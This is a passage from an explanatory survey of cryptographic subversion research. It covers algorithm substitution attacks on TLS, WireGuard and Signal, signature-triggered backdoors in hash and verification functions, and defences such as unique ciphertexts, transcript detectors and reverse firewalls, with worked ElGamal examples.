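A protocol combines several of these routines, so the subverter can choose where to attack it. In *ASAP*, Berndt, Wichelmann and colleagues (2022) analysed TLS, the messaging protocol Signal, and WireGuard, which creates encrypted tunnels between computers. They found that carefully placed ASAs on TLS and WireGuard can leak long-term secrets within a few messages and are unlikely to be noticed. Because a computer uses its long-term secret to prove its identity, the subverter can then impersonate it. The protocol no longer guarantees whom Alice is talking to, and an impostor can read the encrypted messages she sends them.

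Berndt and colleagues show that two properties that make these protocols attractive, forward secrecy and post-compromise security, imply that ASAs are possible. With forward secrecy, someone who steals a long-term key still cannot read earlier conversations. With post-compromise security, a conversation can become private again after an intruder loses access. Protocols achieve both by repeatedly generating fresh random values. A designer could protect the encryption step by following Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway's advice to make it deterministic, but could not remove all the randomness from the protocol without losing forward secrecy.

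Signal resists ASAs better than the other two. Its double ratchet keeps replacing the encryption keys during a conversation, and an ASA needs many more messages to leak the long-term key. In a preprint of the same study, Berndt, Wichelmann and colleagues (2020) report that once this key leaks, their attack completely defeats the messenger's security because of how its developers had chosen to support several devices per user. This weakness is in the app as it was built in 2020, and the developers could fix it without changing the double ratchet.

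Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) have since proposed a finer-grained model of ASAs on protocols, intended to cover a wider range of attacks.

### Backdoors in public algorithms

All the attacks described so far exploit a program that holds a secret key, but many important routines hold none. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short fingerprint, and everyone uses the same function. Checking a signature requires only the signer's public key. These routines have no secret to steal, so Bellare, Riepel and Shea had to define what a subverter would gain by replacing one.

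Their definition has three parts, stated for an honest function f and its substitute f′. Utility means that the subverter can choose any output y and find an input x, in a form that suits the attack, for which f′(x) = y. Undetectability means the same as it does for encryption. Exclusivity means that nobody else can exploit the substitution. An outsider who has the code of both functions, and can ask the subverter for trigger inputs that produce outputs of the outsider's choice, must still be unable to find a new input on which f and f′ differ. Exclusivity implies undetectability, because a tester who could distinguish the functions by running them would have found such an input.

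A simple backdoor could store the hash of a password and obey any input that begins with the password. Reading the code wouldn't reveal the password, but anyone who saw the subverter use it could reuse it to give the program different orders.

Bellare, Riepel and Shea use a digital signature instead, extending a design that Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues used to put a backdoor in a machine-learning model. The substitute function contains a public key, and the subverter keeps the matching private key. If an input contains an instruction with a valid signature, the function returns the output the instruction specifies. Otherwise, it returns the honest function's output. Someone who captures a trigger input can replay it but cannot change the instruction.

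The proof of exclusivity assumes that the signature scheme is strongly unforgeable, meaning that nobody without the private key can produce a new signature, even after seeing many signatures on messages of their choice. This includes a second signature on an already signed message, which would create a new trigger input from an old instruction. The assumption is mild because such schemes can be built from any one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. In practice, the input must also have room for the signature.

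A subverter who replaces the signature check on Alice's phone can make it accept a forged signature on any message under anyone's public key. They can then present a false certificate for her bank. Unique signatures don't help, because the subverter doesn't alter the certificate authority's signing program. The forgery works only on devices that run the substitute code, but a malicious update to a popular library could put that code on many devices.

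A subverted hash function is almost as useful to the subverter. Certificate authorities sign the hash of a certificate's contents, so the subverter can take a genuine certificate, construct a false one with the same hash under the subverted function f′, and copy the authority's signature onto it. In Bellare, Riepel and Shea's example, the false certificate has two extra fields, one for the target hash and one for the subverter's signature. Similarly, if a server stores hashed passwords, a subverter who knows a user's stored hash and the random string that was hashed with the password can construct a different password that the server will accept.

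A real attack had a similar design. On 29 March 2024, Andres Freund reported a backdoor in xz, an open-source compression tool. As Bellare, Riepel and Shea describe it, the attacker could put a signature and data of their choice into a certificate, which made the subverted code behave differently while validating it.

These results weaken the argument that open source solves the problem. If a backdoor is exclusive, a rival government can study every line of the substitute function, and even collect trigger inputs that the subverter has used, without being able to make a new one. The risk that rivals will use the backdoor themselves therefore no longer deters a government from planting one in public code.

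Publishing the code still helps experts look for backdoors. The backdoor is proven undetectable only to testers who run the program, and the construction doesn't disguise the code. A careful reader could find an extra signature check and a public key that the program shouldn't need. But ordinary tests would give nobody a reason to look. The extra check takes time, which might arouse suspicion, but the delay could be hard to notice when hashing is one small step in validating a certificate. An expert who finds the check can remove it, but cannot trigger the backdoor to demonstrate what it does.

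## Removing free choices, and the problem of secret trigger inputs

A subverted encryption program leaks Alice's key through the choices the scheme leaves to it, so one defence is to remove those choices. Bellare and colleagues proved in 2014 that this stops the leak completely, provided Bob's phone can decrypt every message the subverted program sends. A year later, Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering showed that the guarantee no longer holds if the subverter accepts even one decryption failure in 2^128 messages.

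### One acceptable ciphertext

Bob's program decrypts a ciphertext using the key, any state kept from earlier messages, and the associated data, which is public information sent with the message, such as a network address. A scheme has unique ciphertexts if, for every key, state, message and piece of associated data, Bob's program decrypts at most one string to that message.

The honest encryption program must then be deterministic, because if it could produce two ciphertexts for the same message, Bob's program would have to accept both. But a deterministic scheme doesn't always have unique ciphertexts. Carnemolla and Di Raimondo describe a scheme that encrypts deterministically and adds a fixed number of zeros to the end of the ciphertext, which Bob's program cuts off without checking. The honest program sends only one ciphertext per message, but if the tail is 128 bits long, Bob's program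 would accept 2^128 different ones, and a subverted program could put anything in the tail. Bob's program could prevent this by checking that the tail is all zeros.

The definition is also why the receiver needs a memory. For privacy, Alice's "yes" on Monday and her "yes" on Friday must have different ciphertexts. If Bob's program stores nothing between messages, it has to accept either ciphertext on either day, and a subverted program can leak a bit by choosing between them. If both programs count messages, Bob's program accepts Monday's ciphertext only on Monday.

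### Why the subverter learns nothing

Suppose a scheme has unique ciphertexts and a subverted program satisfies decryptability, which means Bob's honest program always recovers what Alice wrote. Alice's first message is "yes". The honest program would send a ciphertext C, which Bob's program would decrypt to "yes". The subverted program sends C′, and by decryptability Bob's program must also decrypt C′ to "yes". Since at most one string decrypts to "yes" in the current state, C′ and C are the same string.

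Bob's program has now received exactly what the honest program would have sent, so its state is also what it would have been with the honest program. The same argument then applies to every later message. The subverted program can therefore send only the honest ciphertexts, whatever it stores and whatever random numbers or subversion key it uses.

In the surveillance game, the subverter therefore sees the same thing whichever way the referee's coin falls, so they guess correctly half the time and their advantage is 2 × 1/2 − 1 = 0. Cryptographers usually prove only that an advantage is too small to matter, and they have to assume that the attacker has limited computing time and cannot break some cipher, but this theorem needs neither assumption. The program also cannot leak the key by refusing to encrypt, because the model allows a refusal to depend only on the lengths of the inputs.

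The theorem guarantees only that the subverted program reveals no more than the honest one. A scheme that sent every message unencrypted would also have unique ciphertexts, so the designer still has to choose a scheme that keeps messages private.

### Turning the nonce into a counter

Bellare and colleagues give a simple scheme that is private and has unique ciphertexts. Alice's and Bob's programs share two keys, K₁ and K₂, and each keeps a counter. The scheme uses a keyed permutation P, which scrambles strings so that no two inputs give the same output, and a keyed function F, which produces a short tag. To encrypt message M with associated data A when the counter is at n, Alice's program computes

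W = P(K₁, n ‖ M)

T = F(K₂, W ‖ A)

where ‖ means joining two strings together. It sends W and T and adds one to its counter. Bob's program reverses P to recover n and M. It accepts the message only if the tag is right and n matches its own counter.

A given message and counter value determine the string that goes into P. P maps that string to a single W, and W and A determine a single T, so Bob's program accepts only one ciphertext. This holds even if P and F are weak, although the scheme's privacy and authenticity depend on both being strong.

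This scheme would probably be slower than those in common use, because the likely candidates for P process each message twice. Bellare and colleagues therefore recommend adapting schemes that use a nonce, or "number used once". As *Reconsidering Generic Composition* (Namprempre, Rogaway and Shrimpton, 2014) explains, these schemes stay secure as long as the nonce never repeats, even if an attacker can predict it. GCM, CCM and OCB, three standard ways of combining encryption with a tag, work this way. Cipher block chaining and counter mode, however, are secure with a random IV but easy to break if the IV is only guaranteed not to repeat.

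A program running a nonce-based scheme can still pick a nonce that carries a message. Bellare and colleagues remove this choice by using the message counter as the nonce. Bob's program keeps the same counter and decrypts with its own value, so Alice's program can't substitute another nonce.

The scheme must also be tidy, meaning that if Bob's program decrypts a ciphertext to M under some nonce, encrypting M under that nonce gives back the same ciphertext. The scheme with the ignored tail is not tidy, because a ciphertext with a nonzero tail decrypts normally, but encrypting the result gives a tail of zeros. In a tidy scheme with an agreed nonce, only one ciphertext decrypts to M. Most nonce-based schemes in practical use are already tidy, so a company adopting this defence could keep its cipher and change only how its programs handle the nonce.

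### The price of determinism

A stranger who uses Bob's public key to write to him shares no counter with him, so a public-key scheme with unique ciphertexts encrypts a given message the same way every time. An eavesdropper can then test a guess by encrypting it, which is the weakness Goldwasser and Micali warned about. Public-key encryption has to be randomised to hide a guessable message, and this gives the program choices again.

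Bellare and Hoang (2015), in *Resisting Randomness Subversion*, worked out how much privacy remains without randomness. Their deterministic scheme protects messages that an attacker cannot guess and that do not depend on the public key. The messages may be closely related, as when someone encrypts and uploads a file, then does so again after changing a few words. Earlier schemes with comparable proofs didn't cover this case, because they required each message to be unpredictable even to someone who had seen the ones before it. Bellare and Hoang accept that users lose privacy for short, guessable messages in exchange for resistance to ASAs.

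Bellare and Hoang also show how to give any deterministic public-key scheme unique ciphertexts. Bob's program decrypts the ciphertext, encrypts the result again with his public key, and rejects the message unless the new ciphertext matches the one it received. For example, if a scheme ignores the first bit of each ciphertext when decrypting, this check rejects any ciphertext whose first bit is wrong. The check adds one encryption per message.

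Cryptographers also built hedged schemes, which use random numbers but also draw on whatever is unpredictable in the message. If someone has corrupted the random number generator, a hedged scheme still protects messages that are hard to guess. Hedging doesn't stop an ASA, because a subverted program can ignore the generator and choose the "random" numbers itself.

Neither the symmetric nor the public-key version of the defence protects key generation. In the surveillance game, the referee draws the users' keys at random, and Bellare and Hoang assume that key generation has good randomness because it happens only once. A subverter who makes Alice's phone generate keys they can predict can decrypt ciphertexts that were produced exactly as specified, so comparing those ciphertexts with the specification won't reveal the attack. The theorem also doesn't cover Bob's program, so it doesn't rule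 out Armour and Poettering's attacks on decryption.

### An input that only the subverter knows

Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering accepted the 2014 proof but questioned its decryptability condition. The condition is stricter than it looks, because it rules out even a subversion that makes Bob's program fail on a single message out of 2^128. The detection game, by contrast, tolerates a negligible chance of being caught, and a subverter who cares about being caught has no reason to insist on a probability of exactly zero.

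Degabriele and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with one that has two parameters. A subversion is (q, δ)-decryptable if, for any sequence of up to q messages, the probability that Bob's program gets any of them wrong is at most δ. The 2014 condition requires δ to be 0 for every q. They proved that if δ may be even slightly above 0, no practical encryption scheme is safe, even if it is deterministic or keeps a counter.

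Their proof uses a secret trigger, which is the subversion key, a random 128-bit string. The subverted program compares each message with the trigger. If they differ, it encrypts the message normally, and if they match, it also attaches the user's key to the ciphertext. A subverter can therefore learn Alice's key by getting her phone to encrypt the trigger once.

Each test has a 1 in 2^128 chance of hitting the trigger, so q tests give a detection advantage of at most q/2^128. For 2^40 tests, or about a trillion, this bound is 2^−88, or roughly 1 in 3 × 10^26. A tester who ran a trillion tests every second would need about 5 billion billion years for an even chance of finding the trigger.

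Knowing the users' keys doesn't help the tester, because the trigger doesn't depend on them. Unlimited computing time doesn't help either. In the biased-ciphertext attack, a tester with unlimited time could in principle break the function that hides the bias. Here, the outputs contain nothing to analyse until the tester happens to try the right input, so only the number of tests matters. Hodges and Stebila's method of resetting the program doesn't help, because the program doesn't need to remember anything.

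The subverter still has to get the trigger into Alice's program. This is easy in the surveillance game, where the subverter chooses the messages. In the game that Bellare, Jaeger and Kane proposed in 2015, the subverter cannot choose messages, and Carnemolla and Di Raimondo point out that a trigger is useless there. How serious the objection is therefore depends on how much control a real subverter has over what a program encrypts.

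Degabriele and colleagues think that a subverter could have enough control over a program's inputs to activate a trigger. The trigger can depend on any information the program receives, including a username, a location or the network addresses in the associated data. Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker can influence such information. Carnemolla and Di Raimondo acknowledge that the attack may seem to require a lot from the subverter, but note that attackers have been able to choose messages in many real cases.

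Some of these triggers would be much easier to find than a random 128-bit string. An IPv4 address, for example, has only 32 bits. A tester who varied the address could try all 4.3 billion possibilities, and a trillion tests would cover them more than 200 times. But the tester would have to guess that the address mattered and keep everything else the trigger depended on at the right value.

When the program does leak a key, the altered ciphertext should fail to decrypt, and Bob might notice. Degabriele and colleagues doubt that users can rely on such failures to detect the attack. Messages sometimes fail for innocent reasons, so one more failure may attract no attention. A subverter who controls the network can also read the key and remove it from the ciphertext before passing the message to Bob. If one company supplies the only program for a messaging service, the subverter may also have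 replaced the decryption routine. Such a replacement is less plausible for an open protocol such as TLS, because many organisations write their own versions.

They also object that the 2014 definition requires too little of detection. Suppose testers could detect each subversion of some scheme with a probability of only 2^−128. No subversion would then satisfy decryptability, so the definition would count the scheme as secure, although in practice nobody would ever detect one.

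### Checking what the program actually sent

Even if nobody can find the trigger by testing, users may still be able to tell when the subverter has used it. Degabriele and colleagues based a new definition on this idea, and it doesn't require decryptability.

In their version of the game, the subverter holds the subversion key and chooses messages to be encrypted, as before. The referee keeps a transcript of each message, its associated data and its ciphertext. When the subverter finishes, a detector receives the transcript and the user's key and must decide whether the honest or the subverted program was running. The detector cannot run the program or inspect its memory.

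A scheme resists subversion if a single detector does at least as well as the subverter in every case:

subverter's advantage ≤ detector's advantage.

The same detector must work against every possible subversion. A subverter may still gain an advantage under this definition, but only with at least an equal risk of being caught.

Schemes with unique ciphertexts meet this definition. The detector can decrypt each ciphertext in the transcript with a trusted copy of the decryption routine and compare the result with the message. If they match, the ciphertext must be the one the honest program would have sent, because no other string decrypts to that message.

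To compare the two advantages, let p be the probability that the subverted program sends at least one wrong ciphertext during the conversation. If it sends none, its output is identical to the honest program's and the subverter learns nothing, so the subverter's advantage is at most p. The detector flags any wrong ciphertext and never flags an honest program, so its advantage is exactly p. The subverter can therefore benefit from the trigger only by using it, which always leaves evidence in the transcript.

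No detector could have a strictly greater advantage than the subverter in every case. For example, if a program sends obvious nonsense in one conversation out of a thousand and otherwise follows its specification, the subverter and the detector both have an advantage of 0.001.

The new definition also separates deterministic from randomised encryption again. A biased-ciphertext attack gives the subverter the whole key, yet its transcript looks normal even to a detector with the user's key. Randomised schemes therefore fail the definition, while schemes with unique ciphertexts pass.

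A detector with a trusted copy of the encryption routine can check any deterministic scheme by encrypting each message again and comparing the two ciphertexts, so it doesn't strictly need unique ciphertexts. With unique ciphertexts, ordinary decryption provides the same check.

The protection is weaker than the 2014 theorem seemed to imply. A clean transcript shows only that nobody exploited the program in that conversation, and the program could still be subverted. If the user checks the transcript afterwards, the subverter may already have the key. Degabriele and colleagues suggest running the detector during the conversation, so that it can block suspicious ciphertexts before they leave the machine. Their detector handles ciphertexts one at a time, so it needs to store only the latest one.

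A component that the subverter doesn't control also has to record the ciphertexts on Alice's side. If the subverter removes the stolen key from a ciphertext on its way to Bob, a transcript made on Bob's phone will look clean. The user must trust the recording component, the detector, and the routine the detector uses to check ciphertexts. Degabriele and colleagues also warn that the definition doesn't cover timing or subverted hardware.

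### When the subverter also steals keys

A subverter who can replace Alice's encryption routine may be able to install other malicious software on her phone that copies her key. Cryptographers call this key exfiltration. Unique ciphertexts do not protect against it, because an attacker with the key can read honest ciphertexts.

*Big-Key Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Kane and Rogaway, 2016) addresses key theft when the encryption algorithm has not been replaced. It makes the key so large that malicious software would have trouble sending all of it out. For each message, the program derives a short working key from the bits at random locations in the big key. A thief who has taken even half as much data as the big key contains is still very unlikely to work out the short key.

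This defence relies on random choices, which a subverted program can exploit. If the program picked the locations with a counter instead, a thief could work out in advance which parts of the key the next messages would need, and steal only those.

Colombo and Vizár (2025) studied the two threats together in *(Im)Possibility of Symmetric Encryption against Coordinated Algorithm Substitution Attacks and Key Exfiltration*. They describe a realistic attack and prove that no symmetric encryption scheme can withstand both on its own, although separate defences exist against each.

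Colombo and Vizár's remedy is to take the randomness from outside the program. Their scheme provably resists simultaneous substitution and key theft when paired with a verifiable source of random values. If others can check which value the source supplied, the program cannot replace it undetected with one that carries a message. If the value is also unpredictable, a thief cannot prepare for it. Users can therefore have randomised encryption without trusting the program to choose the random values, but they have to trust the source that supplies them.

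## Reverse firewalls

Public-key encryption and protocols with forward secrecy need random choices. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz (2015), in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls*, therefore left the randomness in place and had a second device add more. This device sits between Alice's machine and the network and alters the messages that pass between them. It is called a reverse firewall because it protects Alice from her own machine rather than protecting the machine from the outside world. A subverted program can still hide her key in its random values, but the firewall scrambles those values before the message reaches the network.

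### Trusted no more than the network

Alice's employer might pay a security contractor to run the firewall. The device handles her incoming and outgoing messages and has the protocol's public parameters, all of which an eavesdropper on her line would also have. It has no secret keys and no access to the inside of her machine.

Letting the firewall do all the encryption would be simpler, but Alice would then have to trust it with her secrets. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz instead require the protocol to work and be secure without a firewall. If the contractor is corrupt but Alice's program is honest, the firewall is one more attacker on the network, and the protocol already resists those. *Message Transmission with Reverse Firewalls* (Dodis, Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, 2016) notes that this argument needs a protocol that withstands attackers who alter messages as well as those who only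 listen. If the firewall and the program are both corrupt, Alice has no protection.

Firewalls must also stack, meaning that the protocol must still work with several of them in a row. A company might run one firewall of its own, one from a contractor and one from the maker of its network equipment. Alice then needs only one of them to be sound, and she doesn't have to know which.

The idea goes back to Simmons's story of two prisoners who may exchange messages only through a warden. The warden wants to pass on the permitted messages but remove any escape plans hidden in them. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, cryptographers designed "divertible" protocols, in which a warden can re-randomise both sides' messages without either side noticing. Matt Blaze, Gerrit Bleumer and Martin Strauss extended the idea to any two-party protocol. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz call the three researchers'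 definition prescient, but it has a single warden who handles both parties' messages in each round. A reverse firewall serves one party and must alter each message as it arrives. One divertible key-agreement protocol that Blaze and his colleagues gave as an example is insecure under this harder condition.

### Three properties and the leak game

A reverse firewall must maintain functionality, preserve security and resist exfiltration.

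A reverse firewall maintains functionality if the protocol still gives the right results when Alice's program is honest and any reasonable number of copies of the firewall are placed in a row. For a messaging protocol, this means Bob still receives what Alice wrote.

A reverse firewall preserves security if the protocol keeps its original guarantees after a subverter has replaced Alice's program. How hard this is depends on the guarantee. Suppose Alice and Bob use a protocol to toss a fair coin over the network. Ordinarily, the protocol is secure for Alice if Bob can't bias the result on his own. If Alice's program has been subverted, it may help Bob bias the result, so the firewall has to keep the toss fair against both Bob and the program.

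Resistance to exfiltration means that Alice's machine cannot leak anything through the firewall. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz define it with a game called LEAK:

1. The subverter writes a replacement for Alice's program and chooses the inputs. The subverter may also write the programs of other parties, such as a dishonest Bob.
2. A referee tosses a coin to decide whether Alice's machine runs the replacement or the honest program. The firewall is in place either way.
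3. The protocol runs. The subverter sees every message that crossed the network, and everything that the dishonest parties have stored.
4. The subverter guesses which program Alice's machine was running.

The firewall resists exfiltration if no subverter with feasible computing time can tell the two programs apart noticeably better than chance. As in the surveillance game, a subverter who can't tell them apart can't read Alice's key either. If the subverter controls no other party, the game measures only resistance to eavesdroppers, which is easier to achieve.

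Preserving security and resisting exfiltration each have a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the replacement program may do anything, including send nonsense. In the weak version, it must maintain functionality, meaning that the protocol gives the right results except with negligible probability. Dodis and colleagues point out that the weak version still covers the ASAs, backdoored random number generators and subliminal channels in earlier work. The 2014 proof for unique ciphertexts also assumed that the subverted program never caused an error, so a strong firewall protects against programs that the proof excluded.

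The two properties often go together. A firewall keeps an encrypted message secret from eavesdroppers exactly when it stops Alice's machine from leaking information to them. In key agreement, however, a firewall can have one property without the other. If a designer adds a free-form greeting to the start of the protocol, the key is as secret as before, but a subverted program can write Alice's password in the greeting.

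### Re-randomising an ElGamal ciphertext

Most reverse firewalls rely on re-randomisation, which replaces the random part of a message without changing its content. Taher ElGamal's public-key encryption scheme makes this easy. It uses arithmetic modulo a prime, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Real systems use very large primes, but 23 is enough to show the steps.

The generator, 4, is public. Its powers modulo 23 take eleven values before repeating: 1, 4, 16, 18, 3, 12, 2, 8, 9, 13 and 6. These values form the group, and every message must be one of them. Bob's secret key is 3, and his public key is 4³ = 64, which is 18 modulo 23.

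To send the message 9, Alice's program picks an exponent r between 0 and 10 and computes

(u, v) = (4^r, 18^r × 9).

With r = 2, the first number is 16. Since 18² leaves a remainder of 2, the second number is 2 × 9 = 18. The ciphertext is therefore (16, 18). To decrypt it, Bob's program raises 16 to the power of his secret key, which gives 2, and divides 18 by 2 to get 9.

The firewall picks its own exponent s and computes

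(u′, v′) = (u × 4^s, v × 18^s).

With s = 4, the firewall multiplies the first number by 4⁴ = 3 and the second by 18⁴ = 4. Modulo 23, 16 × 3 = 48 leaves 2 and 18 × 4 = 72 leaves 3, so the new ciphertext is (2, 3). Bob's program computes 2³ = 8 and divides 3 by 8. Dividing by 8 modulo 23 is the same as multiplying by 3, because 8 × 3 = 24 leaves 1, so the result is again 9. The firewall needed only the public numbers 4 and 18 and never had the message, r or Bob's secret key.

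The pair (2, 3) is the ciphertext that an honest program would have produced with r = 6, because the two exponents add. The message 9 has eleven possible ciphertexts, one for each exponent, and the biased-ciphertext attack hides its signal in the program's choice among them. But if s is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10, then so is r + s modulo 11, and each of the eleven ciphertexts leaves the firewall with probability 1/11, whatever r the program chose. Even somebody with the subversion key, Bob's secret key and unlimited computing time can learn nothing about r from the new ciphertext.

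The program might instead encrypt Alice's key in place of her message. Bob would then receive her key, but because the firewall outputs a fresh encryption, an eavesdropper without Bob's secret key can't tell what it contains. This protection depends on the decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) assumption that nobody given g, g^x and g^y in a suitable large group can feasibly tell g^(xy) from a random element of the group.

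A program that doesn't maintain functionality might send something that isn't a ciphertext. For example, 5 is not a power of 4 modulo 23, and multiplying it by powers of 4 never produces one. If the firewall only multiplied, a listener could tell whether the program had sent 5 or a group element, and would receive one hidden bit. The general firewall that Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz built from ElGamal encryption therefore checks that both numbers belong to the group, and replaces a malformed ciphertext with two random group elements.

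Bob's machine may also be subverted and could generate a key pair that the subverter can predict. His firewall solves this by re-randomising the public key. In the scheme Dodis and colleagues describe, the firewall raises the two public numbers to random powers α and β, then adjusts each reply so that Bob's old secret key can decrypt it. With α = 2 and β = 3, the public numbers 4 and 18 become 16 and 13. If Alice's program encrypts 9 under these with r = 2, it gets (3, 3). The firewall raises the first number to the power β/α, which is 7 modulo 11, and passes (2, 3) to Bob. His program decrypts this with the old secret key and gets 9.

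### Oblivious transfer and private functions

Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz began with much harder tasks than sending a message, such as oblivious transfer. In this task, Alice holds two messages, m₀ and m₁, and Bob chooses a bit b. Bob should learn m_b and nothing about the other message, and Alice should not learn b.

They adapted an existing protocol to make it easy to re-randomise. Bob's program picks a generator g and random exponents x and y, and sends

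g, g^x, g^y, g^(xy + b).

Under the DDH assumption, Alice can't tell whether the last exponent contains an added 1, so b stays hidden. For each message mᵢ, where i is 0 or 1, her program draws fresh random exponents r and s and uses Bob's four numbers to compute

uᵢ = g^(r + xs)

eᵢ = uᵢ^y × g^((b − i)s) × mᵢ.

When i equals b, the middle factor is 1, so Bob's program divides eᵢ by uᵢ^y and recovers the message. For the other message, the middle factor is a random group element that hides it completely.

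Each party's firewall changes that party's exponents. Alice's firewall uses Bob's four numbers to add random amounts to r and s. Bob's firewall replaces g with a random power of itself and adds random amounts to x and y, then corrects Alice's reply so that his program can still read it. None of these changes affects the bit b, which is never revealed to the firewall.

Alice's firewall is not enough, because her program might contain a trigger. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz describe a program that answers correctly unless Bob's opening message has one particular value, in which case it sends a combination of both of Alice's messages. An honest Bob would almost never send that value, so the program still counts as maintaining functionality, but a dishonest Bob could send it deliberately. They solve this by having Alice run Bob's kind of firewall as well as her own. The added firewall re-randomises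 what Bob sends before it reaches her machine, so he can't deliver the trigger. The combined defence preserves Alice's security in the weak sense, while Bob's firewall alone gives him all the strong guarantees.

A reverse firewall can remove a secret trigger by re-randomising the incoming message that carries it, whereas the detector in Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering's work looks for evidence that somebody has used a trigger. Re-randomising works only when the trigger is in a random part of the message. The firewall can't re-randomise a username or a network address, for example, without breaking the protocol.

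Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz then combined oblivious transfer with Andrew Yao's garbled circuits to build private function evaluation. Alice has a secret function, Bob has a secret input, and Bob should learn the function's output on his input while neither learns anything else about the other's secret. Alice's program writes the function as a network of logic gates and gives each wire two random tags, one for 0 and one for 1. It then encrypts each gate's possible output tags under the tags of that gate's inputs. Bob obtains the tags for his own input bits through oblivious transfer and decrypts one entry per gate until he reaches the output.

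A garbled circuit has many random parts that must fit together, and Alice's firewall has to change them all without information about which tag stands for which bit. Multiplying both tags of a wire by the same random number keeps the circuit working but leaves the ratio between the tags unchanged, and a subverted program could hide a message in that ratio. Yao's method also gives each tag a "location bit", which Bob's program uses to find the next entry to open. In the new construction, the firewall works on encrypted location bits. It multiplies a tag by a second random number if the tag's location bit is 1, and randomly flips the location bits.

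An earlier construction by Craig Gentry, Shai Halevi and Vinod Vaikuntanathan could also re-randomise garbled circuits, but only honestly built ones. If a subverted program built the circuit, an observer could still recognise it after re-randomisation. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz call that a fatal flaw in this setting.

They also showed how to give any protocol a firewall that strongly resists exfiltration to eavesdroppers. Each party publishes an ElGamal key, everyone encrypts all later messages under the recipient's key, and the firewalls re-randomise both keys and ciphertexts. A party who wants to abort must keep sending encrypted messages until the protocol ends, because stopping early could be a signal. Because the messages are encrypted, a firewall can no longer check what they contain, or even whether one of them equals a particular value. Another firewall that protected Alice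 by checking or changing the messages might therefore stop working.

These results show how much a firewall without secrets can achieve, but not that running one is practical. Dodis and colleagues, two of whom designed the 2015 protocols, describe those protocols as very inefficient and mostly of theoretical interest.

### Sending a message efficiently

Alice can send Bob a message in two rounds using ElGamal encryption with a firewall for each of them. Bob's program sends a public key, and Alice's program replies with a ciphertext. But this protocol applies slow public-key operations to the whole message.

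The usual remedy is hybrid encryption, which encrypts the message with a random symmetric key and uses Bob's public key to encrypt only that key. Dodis and colleagues show that this fails behind a firewall. A subverted program can encrypt every message with the same symmetric key, which the subverter knows. Re-randomising the public-key part changes the encrypted form of the key but not the key itself, so the subverter can still decrypt the message.

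To prevent this, the firewall would have to turn a message encrypted under one symmetric key into the same message encrypted under another, without knowing either key. Dodis and colleagues sketch a proof that any symmetric scheme allowing this could itself serve as a public-key scheme. Such a scheme would therefore lose the speed that is the reason for using symmetric encryption.

Alternatively, Alice and Bob can choose the key together, with messages that pass through the firewall. In Diffie–Hellman key agreement, Alice's program sends g^a, Bob's sends g^b, and both compute g^(ab). Alice's firewall can raise the messages in both directions to a random power α, so both programs compute g^(abα) instead. This corrects for a bad choice of a by Alice's program.

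Bob's side is harder to protect. His program receives Alice's value before sending its own, so it can try different values of b until the resulting key begins with a 0 or has some other pattern that helps the subverter. Dodis and colleagues note that this problem affects every protocol in which a party can still influence the key after learning what it will be.

They solved it with a commitment scheme, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. Bob's program first sends a commitment to g^b, then Alice's program sends g^a, and only then does Bob's program open the commitment, so it can't change b after seeing Alice's value. The firewall can turn a commitment to g^b into a fresh commitment to g^(bα) without opening it. The three-message protocol is roughly as fast as those in common use, but it protects only against eavesdroppers.

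An attacker who can alter messages could pose as Bob to Alice and as Alice to Bob. Protocols normally prevent this by having both sides sign everything they have sent and received, so that any difference reveals the tampering. But a reverse firewall alters messages by design, so the two sides see different messages even without an attacker. They therefore need to sign a value that stays the same when the firewall alters their messages but changes when an impostor does.

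Dodis and colleagues found such a value with a bilinear map, a function e that combines two group elements so that e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab). Suppose Alice's program sends g^a and Bob's sends g^b. The firewall changes these to g^(aα) and g^(bα) before passing them on. Alice's program computes e(g^a, g^(bα)) and Bob's computes e(g^(aα), g^b). Both get e(g, g)^(abα), and each signs it. The firewall can calculate the same value from the messages it handles and check the signatures, but it can't compute the actual key, which is a hash of g^(abα). The signatures have to be unique, with only one valid signature per message, so that a subverted program can't leak information by choosing among several.

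The protocol takes four messages and a small, fixed number of public-key operations. Alice's program then encrypts her text with the deterministic scheme that Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway proposed in 2014. The firewall supplies randomness where the protocol needs it, and the program makes no random choices during encryption.

These guarantees are weak in the technical sense that they assume the subverted program maintains functionality. Dodis and colleagues describe what they call an attack by refusal, in which Alice's program communicates normally unless her bank account number starts with a zero. To hide a refusal, the firewall would have to send a convincing message in Alice's place. It can't do that if the protocol requires her signature, because it doesn't have her signing key.

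A second leak remains if the program can influence what Alice sends. Once the key is fixed, a program that chooses the message can try different texts until it finds one whose ciphertext starts with several zeros, which an eavesdropper can see. Bossuat, Bultel and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Reverse Firewalls for the Real World*, argue that no firewall can stop this without a key, because symmetric ciphertexts tolerate so little alteration.

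Their protocol therefore gives the firewall a key. Alice's program and the server agree on two keys and share one with the firewall, which uses it to add a second layer of encryption. Only the two endpoints have the other key, so a corrupt firewall still can't read the messages. The protocol protects the whole conversation from an attacker between the firewall and the server, provided the server follows it. But the firewall now has to hold secrets and the server has to support the protocol, so deploying it takes more than plugging in a device that holds no secrets.

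### Signal and quantum-safe key exchange

Signal keeps replacing its keys by attaching new Diffie–Hellman values to its messages and mixing the resulting shared secrets into later keys, as Perrin, Marlinspike and Schmidt describe in *The Double Ratchet Algorithm* (2025). A firewall for Signal has to handle each new random value, because a subverted program could choose any of them badly.

In *Guarding the Signal*, Dodis, Magri and colleagues (2025) designed a version of the Signal protocol that works with reverse firewalls and adds only constant overhead. They describe it as the first subversion-resilient secure messaging protocol in the reverse-firewall model. They also adapted X3DH, the procedure two Signal users follow to agree on their first key.

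The new component, continuous key agreement with tamper detection, lets the two sides keep agreeing on keys even if an active attacker can alter part of the exchange. This is difficult, as in the four-message protocol, because a helpful firewall also alters messages, so the programs can't treat every change as an attack. The guarantee again covers only subverted programs that maintain functionality. These include the ASAs on Signal that Berndt, Wichelmann and colleagues described, as long as the altered app keeps delivering messages correctly.

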